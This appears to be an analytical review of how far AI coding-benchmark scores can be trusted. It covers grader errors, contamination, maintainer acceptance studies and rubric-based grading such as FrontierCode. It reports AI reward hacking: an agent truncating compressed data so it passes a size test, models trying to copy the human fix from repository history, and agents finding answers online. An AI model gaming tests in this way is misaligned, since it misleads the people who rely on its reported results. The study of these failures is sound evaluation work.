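They next had a language model write tests on which the AI patch and the human fix would behave differently, and it succeeded for 29.6% of the accepted patches. Different behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but couldn't judge the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the correct behaviour. From this they estimate that about 11% of accepted patches are wrong, which adds roughly 6 points to a tool's score.

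Those 51 undecided patches help explain why later estimates vary. *SWE-ABS* had a model write plausible but faulty versions of each human fix, and then write tests to catch them. These tests rejected 19.78% of 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found only 7.6% of accepted patches wrong on the same benchmark, where it tested a newer model, and 29.2% wrong on SWE-Bench Pro. It used an AI agent to compare each patch with the task description and write a test for any requirement that the patch seemed to miss. The test counted only if the reference solution passed it, the patch failed it, and a second agent agreed that the task description required that behaviour.

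Estimates of how often graders err differ most for DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve. Epoch AI describes it as 113 original tasks with hand-written graders that check what the code does instead of how it does it. Datacurve's audit found that these graders accepted 0.3% of wrong solutions and rejected 1.1% of correct ones, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. But Yao and colleagues found that 43.5% of the runs that passed DeepSWE broke a requirement of the task. When *Veritas* (2026) removed one piece of the reference solution, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks still gave the incomplete solution full marks.

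Datacurve's figures look too good. They rest on 30 tasks and a model judge, and model judges can be poor at deciding whether a run passes. In *TeamBench* (2026), three of them marked 285 runs as pass or fail. Their agreement was 0.74 (1 is perfect) when they could see the official verdict, but 0.07, barely better than chance, when they couldn't. A failing test that anyone can rerun is better evidence that some behaviour is missing, but Yao and colleagues still rely on a model to decide whether the task required that behaviour. In a cheaper version of their audit, they reused tests written for one run to check other runs of the same task, and the number of DeepSWE passes they rejected rose from 1,240 to 1,822. They attribute the disagreement between the two versions mainly to ambiguous prompts.

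Audits of SWE-Bench Pro differ on whether its scores are too high or too low. According to Datacurve's judge, the graders accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. If those rates are right, the formula gives a true success rate of about 64% for an observed score of 51.4%. Yao and colleagues lower the same 51.4% to 36.4%. But they looked only for false positives and assumed that the tests never require more than the task does, so their correction could only lower the score.

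Similar faults occur in other kinds of task. *Veritas* found that a grader for a gene analysis ignored wrongly listed genes, so an agent could add extra ones without penalty. In 24 of 146 customer service tasks, an agent that did nothing passed the check on the database. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research, found that nine of 168 runs had failed despite correct results. Developers may also be slow to suspect the grader. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 grader faults in a benchmark for reviving old software, 24 of which rejected good work. In all but one case, the developers had first blamed the model.

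### Answers that models have already seen

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test items or their solutions. SWE-bench is very exposed to this because its issues and fixes are on public websites. To test for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each item over 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out details. One judge model rated how much the responses revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't contained the answer. All three models had memorized at least some items. Given only an item's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected rule for valid usernames and the exact line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment word for word.

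This shows that the models had seen the material, but not how many points they gained from it. A better clue to that number is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 said that Django, the web framework involved, might have added such a parameter around version 4.1. If all 31 items require this sort of memory, they account for 6 points of the score.

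Comparing scores on familiar and unfamiliar items is another way to detect contamination. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found that models did much better on the programming problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones. However, common problems may also be easier, which could explain some of the gap. Developers know about the risk of contamination, and Ganhotra notes that the launch announcements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both mention memorisation in footnotes to their coding scores.

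### Reward hacking and what the logs show

A contaminated model may use leaked answers without detecting that they are leaked. In reward hacking, an agent instead satisfies the grader without doing the work the grader is meant to check. In one DeepSWE task, an agent had to write compressed snapshots of a program's state, and the tests checked that a new snapshot was smaller than an earlier one. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote code that cuts the compressed data off one byte short of the limit if it is too big. The shortened snapshot passes the size test but can't be decompressed. A proper test would decompress the snapshot and check its contents.

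Yao and colleagues found this by having an agent read the patch for signs such as expected answers written directly into the code, special treatment for the inputs that the tests use, attempts to detect the test environment, and changes to the grading software. The agent also checked which parts of the patch the tests never ran. A suspicion counted only if it led to a new test that the patch failed.

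An agent might copy the human fix from the repository's later history, and the patch would look like excellent work with no sign of the copying. AI Engineer (2026), in its account of a talk at its World's Fair conference, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to do this in 25% of examined runs, Opus 4.7 in 18%, Gemini models in about 1% and GPT models in none. The account doesn't give the number of successful attempts or the exact number of runs. Epoch AI prevents this kind of copying by deleting the later history.

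To catch wrong verdicts, researchers need the log, a record of everything the agent read, wrote and did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of what logs have revealed. Agents in hacking tests found the answers on blogs, and web-browsing agents opened the benchmark's own dataset. Logs can also reveal correct work that the grader marked wrong. METR found a scoring bug that had lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on one set of tasks by 16%.

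They recommend starting with a specific question and making sure that the logs contain everything needed to answer it. Researchers then write a rubric for the behaviour, have a model apply it, and compare a sample of its labels with human labels. Finally, they check how the behaviour relates to the scores. If nearly all the cheating happens in runs that fail anyway, for example, it isn't inflating the results.

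Kirgis and colleagues looked for faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 tasks in which an agent deals with a simulated airline customer. They began with tasks that almost every model failed or on which better models did worse, since both patterns suggest a fault in the task. Model judges read the logs without seeing the official result, and the researchers checked each suspect task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the actions marked as correct broke the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When the researchers dropped these 25 tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

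The doubling doesn't by itself show that the 25 dropped tasks were faulty, because removing any tasks that models fail raises the average. But the scores imply that models solved those tasks consistently less than 2% of the time, as one would expect if the tasks were nearly impossible to pass. Together with the manual checks, this makes the explanation fairly convincing.

One objection is that logs are too long for people to read in bulk, so researchers depend on model judges, which also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than completing the task. That seems right for a concrete behaviour, such as opening the repository's history, but the *TeamBench* result suggests more caution when the judge has to decide whether the work is correct.

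### Can benchmarks be repaired, and do rankings survive?

Many of these faults can be fixed. Running all the project's tests and deleting the repository's later history are both simple improvements. But SWE-bench Verified was itself meant to repair SWE-bench, and repairs can also add new faults. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* were at first too strict for 53 of the 500 items, and the researchers had to correct those by hand.

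*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training agents, in which flawed tasks proved hard to repair. A repair was accepted only if two models both classified it as not leaking the solution and the task then passed the whole audit again. Of 588 attempts, 184 met this standard. The auditors almost always left the tests unchanged, so they had to put any missing detail in the task description, where it could easily give away the solution.

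Ganhotra suggests publishing the faults instead of waiting for someone to fix them all. Every score would come with the results of any audit, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks, and a second score on the cleaner items. Outsiders can't calculate that second score from OpenAI's audits because OpenAI hasn't yet published its verdict on each task.

The other defence is that rankings may be right even if the scores are wrong. The formula supports this when n and f are the same for every system, because the better system still scores higher, although the gap shrinks. With n = 0.05 and f = 0.15, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.

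The evidence is mixed on whether stronger tests change how systems rank. Wang and colleagues' three tools kept the same order under the full test suites. *SWE-ABS* reported a rank correlation of 0.82 between the leaderboard before and after its changes (1 means the same order). The leading system fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The original top five were within 2.4 points of each other, close to the sampling error for 500 items, so their original order meant little. A milder set of extra tests, which affected only 10 items, gave a correlation of 0.98. Stronger tests seem to preserve the broad difference between good and bad systems but not the order of close rivals. They also lower scores by about 15 points on average, which matters when estimating how much of the work a system can do.

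Rankings are least trustworthy when the grader's error rates differ between systems. Suppose one system really solves 60% of the tasks and another 62%, with n = 0.05 for both. If 15% of the first system's wrong answers pass but only 5% of the second's do, the first scores 63% and the second 61%, so the worse system ranks higher. Contamination and reward hacking can both produce such differences. If some of the Claude models' attempts to recover the human fix succeeded, a benchmark that left the history in place would rank them too high relative to GPT models that never tried.

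## Would the people responsible for the code accept work that passes the tests?

Even perfect tests would not cover everything maintainers care about. Maintainers have to read the code, document it and keep it working for years, so they may reject a patch that does exactly what the issue asked. Two studies have measured how often this happens by running tests on AI patches and then having people review them.

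### A small study in which nothing was ready to merge

The first, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, uses 18 issues from two large open-source projects: 15 from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per issue on average during METR's experiment on whether AI speeds up their work.

METR gave the issues to an agent that ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple scaffold and had no access to the tests. On average, 38% of its attempts passed all the tests that came with the human fix (95% interval: ±19 percentage points). METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the human fix on GitHub.

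METR's staff then picked one attempt per issue at random and had time to review 15 of them. They asked whether the project could merge the work without substantial changes. The answer was no for all 15, including the four that had passed the tests. They looked for five types of failure:

| Type of failure | Among the 4 that passed | Among the 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
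| Too few tests for the new code | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 3 | 8 of 9 that needed it |
| Errors in formatting, style or type declarations | 3 | 8 |
| Other quality problems, such as wordy or brittle code | 2 | 7 |

Only the first row is about what the code does. The other four are non-functional failures, which make code harder to check, understand or maintain. They were roughly as common in the patches that passed the tests as in those that failed, so passing was a poor indicator of whether a patch had these failures, at least in this small sample.

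One stdlib-js issue asked for a function to extract part of a text by counting characters as a reader sees them. A family emoji looks like one character, but a computer stores it as several joined together, and JavaScript's ordinary slicing function can split it. The agent's function passed a thorough set of tests, and METR judged that it worked the same way as the human-written one. But it was longer, because the agent had written new code to count the characters when the project already had a function for that, and had added unnecessary input checks. The agent also didn't include adequate tests and documentation, and it made formatting errors. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

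The four patches that passed needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the developers had taken to do the whole job. The average for all 15 patches was 42 minutes. A patch that needs repair could still be useful to someone willing to finish it, which a yes-or-no verdict on merging doesn't capture. The estimates are rough, though, because METR's staff made them by comparing each patch with the human fix, without asking the developers who wrote that fix.

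The "none mergeable" result is less decisive than it sounds. Even if maintainers would accept half of all patches that pass, four rejections in a row would happen one time in 16. The reviewers were also not the people responsible for the code. The agent was told to run the project's style checks, but its instructions didn't mention the project's documentation, so some documentation may be missing because nobody asked for it.

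### Maintainers review 296 AI patches

The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is much stronger. METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

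The patches came from Epoch AI's existing runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers removed leftover debugging files and uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood before the fix. The maintainers then reviewed each patch on GitHub as they would any other pull request. They accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and rated from 0 to 100 how close it was to being mergeable. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written it.

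The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 that had failed. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, mixed in with the AI patches. The projects had originally merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a score of 100% means that the maintainers accepted the model's patches as often as the human fixes.

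After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points (standard error 2.2). Both gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The gap appeared in all three projects, including scikit-learn (18.3 points) and Sphinx (23.3 points).

These figures assume that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. To check this, maintainers reviewed the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues. This sample is small, and OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests in many of the items that its model kept failing. But correcting for the rate of wrongful rejections that the maintainers found hardly changed the results.

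### Is it fair to divide by the human rate?

Suppose a model submits 100 patches, of which 60 pass the tests and maintainers accept 24. The raw gap is 36 points. Dividing 24 by 0.68, the rate at which maintainers accept the human fixes, gives about 35 and reduces the gap to 25 points. The test score needs no adjustment because the human fixes pass the tests by definition. Since the division removes 11 points from the gap, it matters whether it is justified.

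If maintainers reject 32% of the human-written patches that their own projects once merged, a model whose patches were all just as good would score only 68% in this study. Comparing that 68% with a test score out of 100 would make the model look worse than it is.

But the division assumes that every rejected human fix was good, and some may have had real flaws. If maintainers accept 80% of good patches, the 24 acceptances correspond to 30 good patches and the gap is 30 points. Maintainers can also accept bad patches. If they accept 68% of good patches and 10% of the bad ones that pass the tests, the 24 acceptances imply about 31 good patches. In both cases, the adjusted figure overstates the model's performance.

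A more serious problem, in the other direction, is that the AI patches were first drafts, whereas projects usually merge a human fix after a reviewer has commented on it and the developer has revised it. If maintainers would accept only 40% of human first drafts, adjusting for that rate would turn the same 24 acceptances into 60 out of 100, and the gap would disappear. The 40% is invented, since METR had no human first drafts to test. The comparison is fair as a measure of how close a single AI attempt comes to finished human work, and people tend to assume that standard when they read that a model "resolved" an issue. It can't show whether AI or human programmers are better, and METR warns against using it that way.

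The 68% is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. Its standard error is about 7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. In the invented example, that puts the adjusted acceptance rate between 30% and 44%, and the gap between 16 and 30 points. There is still a gap across that whole range, but the study's standard error of 2.7 doesn't include this uncertainty, so the margin around "about 24 points" should be wider.

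Judging by the maintainers' progress ratings, fussiness about details explains only part of the gap. About 85% of the human fixes scored at least 80 out of 100, so most of the rejected ones must have been close to acceptable. When METR counted any AI patch with a score above 80 as a success, the raw gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. So some of the rejected AI patches needed only finishing touches, but many others were well short of what the maintainers wanted.

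### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers sorted their reasons for rejecting patches into three main groups: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors.

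Those rejected patches are false positives that better tests could catch. At the rates found by Wang and colleagues (11%) and *SWE-ABS* (20%), they would make up 7 to 12 of the 60 passing patches in the invented example and explain a quarter to a half of the 25-point adjusted gap. The rest of the gap would remain even with better tests, because it concerns things the tests were never meant to check.

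The mix of problems in the patches changed from model to model, and test scores alone would not have revealed most of these changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, acceptance barely rose, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality.

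Two models can score about the same on a benchmark and still leave maintainers with quite different amounts of work. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches in the sample and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

### Would feedback or better tools close the gap?

The agents in the March 2026 study had one attempt and received no feedback. Microsoft published figures the same month that show how agents do under more normal conditions, where reviewers can ask for revisions. Over ten months, GitHub's Copilot coding agent had opened 878 pull requests, each requested by a maintainer, in dotnet/runtime, the central repository of Microsoft's .NET programming platform. Reviewers merged 535 and closed 253, while 90 were still open, so 67.9% of the decided pull requests were merged. The rate was 87.1% for pull requests by Microsoft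 staff and 79.7% for those by outside contributors.

That looks much better than METR's result, but the tasks were different. Maintainers chose tasks they thought the agent could handle and kept much of the harder work for themselves. The agent succeeded 84.7% of the time when cleaning up old code but only 54.5% when improving performance, so the overall rate depends heavily on which tasks people assign.

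Some of the closed pull requests also contained decent work. One issue proposed that .NET should reject certain odd search patterns, and the agent made the change cleanly. To do so it had to alter existing tests, and the engineer realised from reading them that the old behaviour was deliberate. The engineer then closed the pull request and the issue. This cannot happen in METR's sample, because every SWE-bench issue led to a fix that the maintainers wanted.

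Feedback doesn't always make work acceptable. Another task, switching to a Windows cryptography library, went through several rounds of comments and more than 20 commits (saved sets of changes), but the team still closed it.

Preparation seems to matter too. When Microsoft first used the agent in May 2025, a firewall stopped it from downloading the packages it needed, so it was proposing code that it couldn't compile. The success rate was 38.1% before the team began fixing the setup and writing instructions, and 69% afterwards. Microsoft credits the preparation rather than better models. It probably overstates the effect, because the earlier rate comes from at most 24 pull requests, and both the models and the choice of tasks changed over the following months. But an agent that can't build the project is at a disadvantage, and benchmark scores don't measure setup problems like this one.

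METR's reviewers also worked without continuous integration, which automatically runs tests and style checks on each new pull request, because it no longer ran on such old versions of the projects. It would normally flag many formatting errors before a maintainer looked at the code, and an agent could correct them. Its absence probably added some rejections for code quality. But METR also told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automatic grader, and asked them to overlook missing tests. Overlooking missing tests favored the models considerably, because inadequate tests had been the most common problem among the passing patches in the first study.

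The age of the issues could bias the result either way. A maintainer might recognise a human fix that the project merged years ago and judge it leniently, which would raise the 68% and make the adjusted gap too big. But the same fixes may have been in the models' training data, and a model that reproduced one would tend to satisfy the maintainers as well as pass the tests, an advantage it would not have on new issues.

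Critics also suspect that METR's scaffolds are too simple, since companies have put so much work into their own coding tools. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this by comparing time horizons measured with METR's usual scaffolds to those measured with Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5. To see whether the differences could be due to chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from the results. Claude Code beat METR's usual scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, about the same as a coin toss, and Codex did so in only 14.5%.

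So a better scaffold is unlikely to change the test scores much. But the experiment used automatically graded tasks and did not test whether maintainers prefer the code these tools produce. The tools' long built-in instructions might well make the code more to maintainers' liking. The tools are also designed for use with a person present. METR noticed that GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering to do more "if you want", although nobody was there to reply.

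### Is accepted work improving as fast as the scores?

METR fitted a straight line to the five models' results by release date and found that adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the 95% interval, about −1 to 20 points, includes zero.

The result also depends on which models and projects are included. When the researchers dropped GPT-5 and kept only models that had led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In Sphinx, test scores rose 21.4 points a year faster than acceptance, while in scikit-learn acceptance seemed to rise faster than test scores. METR rightly calls its evidence on the trend weak.

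Even if the gap in points between test scores and acceptance rates is really widening, that doesn't show that agents are learning to satisfy tests at the expense of quality. That would require a fall in the share of passing patches that maintainers accept. Suppose that share stays at 40% while a model's successor raises the pass rate from 30% to 60%. Accepted patches then go from 12% to 24%, or from about 18% to 35% after adjustment. The test score gains 30 points and the adjusted acceptance rate only about 18, although passing patches are as good as before.

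Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes much further and argues from the same data that the models made no progress in programming for over a year. The blog tests this by predicting each of the five models' acceptance rates from a line fitted to the other four. A flat line gave an average squared error of 0.0100, or a typical miss of about 10 percentage points, compared with 0.0129, or about 11 points, for a rising line.

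That difference is tiny, and there are only five data points. A model with 20 accepted patches out of 95 has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, or 6 after adjustment, so real improvements from one model to the next could easily be too small to detect. The flat line also doesn't show the shift in the reasons for rejection. A patch that only needs tidying up is progress over one that fails the tests, even if both count as zero. The blog post is a useful warning about how little the acceptance data can prove, but its conclusion doesn't follow from that data.

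The researchers also converted the scores into time horizons. According to The Decoder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on maintainers' decisions. Both estimates are uncertain because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and the researchers had to extrapolate. Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, expects even two- to tenfold gaps to close quickly. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, a sixfold gap amounts to a delay of about 11 months, but only if accepted work improves as fast as test scores.

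### What about the models of 2026?

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the March 2026 study, came out in 2025, and several generations of models have followed. A direct replication would have maintainers review the newer models' patches without knowing where they came from. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, where the original study appeared, included no such replication.

The closest substitute for review by maintainers is analysis by software. In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4 and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-item subset of SWE-bench. Opus 4.6 solved 133 items and Sonnet 4 solved 108. For the 71 items that both models solved, the researchers compared the patches using two programs that look for problems in code without running it. CodeQL searches for known faults in security, reliability and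 maintainability, and CodeScene scores how well the code is structured.

Opus 4.6 made smaller changes, with a median of three lines compared with six, but neither program's results showed a clear improvement. CodeQL gave the same result for both patches in 66 of the 71 pairs, so the test could not have reached significance even if Opus 4.6 had done better in all five of the others. A similar comparison of two DeepSeek models was just as inconclusive.

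These programs also probably don't measure what maintainers want. Sun and colleagues ran them on the human fixes too, and CodeQL flagged 50.5% of those as making the code worse, compared with 5.3% to 14.8% of the AI patches. It is more likely that CodeQL's warnings have little to do with why maintainers accept a patch than that the fixes the projects merged were much worse than the AI's. So the study is weak evidence against a big improvement in tidiness and hardly any evidence about acceptance.

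Data from public projects are more plentiful. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two studies in which maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones. In one of them, Watanabe and colleagues compared pull requests made using Claude Code with others by the same people in the same projects, so the difference can't be due to agents' users being worse programmers. But a low merge rate can have causes other than bad code. Ehsani and colleagues labelled rejected agent pull requests by hand and found that most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, because they duplicated other work, or because the build or tests failed.

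Reviewers on public projects can often see that an agent wrote the code, and this may affect their decision. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) looks at pull requests for files that tell software how to set up servers and networks. Within the same repositories, maintainers merged fewer pull requests from openly labelled agents for nearly every type of change, but not fewer when a developer had used an agent without saying so. Labelled work may face closer scrutiny, or developers may check an agent's work more carefully before submitting it under their own name. Either way, the merge rate partly reflects something other than the code. METR's reviewers avoided this problem because they didn't know who had written each patch.

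Maintainers' standards also vary. stdlib-js and scikit-learn are mature projects with many contributors and strict rules. One reader in the discussion of *Are LLMs not getting better?* on the forum LessWrong describes merging every AI pull request on a one-person project and dealing with any problems later. Such a maintainer would accept nearly everything that passes the tests, so the 24-point gap shouldn't be generalized to all software.

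Maintainers can also accept code that turns out to be faulty. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracks 6,774 agent pull requests after maintainers merged them. The odds that one later needed a fix were 1.62 times those for human work in the same repositories. If 10% of human merges needed fixing, about 15% of agent merges would. Few of these faults are likely to be disastrous. In Microsoft's repository, the team reversed only 3 of the agent's 535 merged changes (0.6%), compared with 0.8% of everyone else's. But when they were merged, the changes that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the others. The best warning sign was the number of commits made before the merge.

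## Can expert judgement be built into an automatic score?

METR's result depended on maintainers reading each patch, so extending it to a new model means recruiting them again. Maintainers could avoid this by writing down their standards for each task once and having software apply them to every new patch. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, released a benchmark of this kind in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The benchmark is meant to measure "mergeability", meaning whether a maintainer would merge the agent's work.

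The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. The agent also gets the project's general rules on testing, formatting and style, and has to work out the rest from the code.

### From patch to score

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ program that prints warnings in many places. The agent must write a single function, LOG_WARNING(), and use it for every warning in the codebase. The function must add the prefix "warning:" and send the message to standard error, the output channel for problems, even if the user hasn't asked for detailed output.

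FrontierCode starts with familiar checks. The grader adds its own tests to the repository, runs them and then removes them. For jsonschema, a test could trigger a warning and check where it appears. The grader also runs commands to check that the project still builds, old features still work and the code meets the formatting rules.

Next, it runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they have to fail, because a test that passes with the bug still present can't detect it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' performance fixes that maintainers had merged, and in 17 of 28 the accompanying tests passed on the unfixed code. Some of those tests may still have been useful, since a speed-up shouldn't change a program's answers and a test of the answers should pass both before and after. A test can also fail on the unfixed code while checking very little. In the jsonschema task,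 any test that calls LOG_WARNING() will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist yet.

Other checks limit the scope of the change. They can restrict which files the agent edits and how many lines it changes, and a model can check that an edit stays within, say, one function.

Some tasks have many valid solutions, and fixed tests would reject some of them over a name or the wording of an error message. For these tasks, a tool called mutagent has a language model adapt the tests or the application code to the agent's choices before the tests run. A correct solution to the Pylint item could then pass without using the name get_annotation. But the model could also remove a real requirement along with the arbitrary one, and Lu and colleagues give no separate error rate for this step.

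Finally, a model judge scores the patch against written criteria for qualities such as readability and good design. The patch meets a criterion if its score reaches a set threshold.

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is a criterion that a patch must meet to be merged, and a patch that fails one scores zero on the task. Otherwise the score is the weighted share of the criteria the patch meets.

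Claude Opus 4.8 failed the jsonschema task on a blocker about warnings that run over several lines. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the rest directly to standard error, which C++ calls std::cerr:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
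std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so a test of the output can't distinguish them. But if someone later changes LOG_WARNING() to write to a file, the second version will split each message between the file and the screen. That objection is sensible, and ordinary benchmarks miss problems of this kind. FrontierCode gives the patch a zero, the same score as one that doesn't compile, and it is less clear that the patch deserves that. A maintainer could ask for the change in one comment, and the agent could probably make it in a minute.

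The score is also easy to mistake for the share of patches that maintainers would merge. If a model clears every blocker on 60% of tasks and earns 80% of the available weight on those tasks, its score is 48%. Cognition reports the pass rate separately.

### How the makers look for errors in a rubric

If a test suite passes a bad patch or fails a good one, its author can find that patch and fix the tests. A rubric is harder to check because two working patches can deserve different scores. Its author also has to make sure that the better patch scores higher, and by a reasonable margin.

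Lu and colleagues have each task's author check whether its grading is too lenient or too strict. The author first acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution, such as one that converts only the warnings the tests trigger. Devin looks for such tricks too. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If it fails, the rubric is too rigid. The author also writes four solutions meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100%, to check that the rubric distinguishes degrees of quality. An experienced reviewer and a Cognition researcher then check the task, and the researchers solve a random subset of the tasks themselves.

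Outsiders can't repeat these checks, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a similar benchmark of 100 tasks with weighted criteria and must-pass blockers. Nearly half of the tasks come with alternative, lazy and adversarial patches that the grader has to classify correctly. Pigott released 24 of the tasks with their graders and kept the rest private, so outsiders can inspect a sample.

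Cognition's main evidence that its checks work is an 81% reduction in errors, but Lu and colleagues describe this figure in two ways. At the top of their post, they describe it as the reduction in false positives compared with SWE-Bench Pro. Further down, they describe it as the reduction in all misclassifications compared with "other leading benchmarks". Using Datacurve's error rates for SWE-Bench Pro, an 81% cut in false positives alone would lower them from 8.5% to 1.6% but could leave false negatives at 24%. If both kinds of error fell by 81%, false negatives would drop to about 5%.

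SWE-Bench Pro is also an easy benchmark to improve on, since OpenAI judged about 30% of its tasks to be broken. Lu and colleagues don't explain who decided which of FrontierCode's verdicts were wrong. That hardly matters for a failed calculation, but whether a verdict about good style is wrong depends mostly on who is judging.

### A stricter second version

The first scores were low. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks, a set called Main. On the 50 hardest, it scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. A later revision gives zero to any run that looked up the solution on the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. By the autumn, the best models scored over 50% on Main.

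Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) describes harder tasks and stricter grading than in version 1.1. The tasks come from 55% more repositories, the reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, and there are 43% more blocking criteria.

Adding blockers can lower scores considerably even if the models and tasks stay the same. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of clearing each blocker, independently of the others. It will clear all seven blockers 48% of the time (0.9⁷) if there are seven, and all ten 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) if there are ten. Grading errors accumulate in the same way. If the grader wrongly fails a good patch on 2% of blockers, a flawless patch with ten blockers gets a zero 18% of the time.

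Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. They cover unstated requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the existing code. In one example, the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code, and the agent is expected to also find and fix the same bug in a related part. The early agent's attempt at the Astropy item would fail a criterion like this because it overlooked the handling of NO.

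Thoroughness criteria deliberately test requirements that the task doesn't state, which is a common complaint about benchmarks. OpenAI counted such hidden requirements as faults when it audited SWE-bench Verified. They should be judged by whether a competent engineer could have worked them out. Nobody could infer the name get_annotation, but anyone who read the surrounding code could have found the second bug. The rule for multi-line warnings is less clear-cut, and maintainers might well disagree about it.

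Scores fell for every model that Cognition compared, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode, 3.6 points above Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by the same margin in Pigott's benchmark, 67.3% to 63.7%, and that difference was not statistically significant even with 100 tasks and five runs of each. The order of the top few models on FrontierCode is therefore uncertain, although they are far ahead of the rest. Opus 5.5 and Astra are at the top of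 both benchmarks, which is mildly reassuring because the two were built separately.

### Does the score measure mergeability?

Lu and colleagues write that any pull request that meets the criteria "would actually be approved". Their argument for content validity is good, because the people who review changes to these projects wrote the criteria. But a maintainer who writes down standards in advance may change their mind when reviewing an actual patch, as the .NET engineer did after reading Copilot's changes to the old tests.

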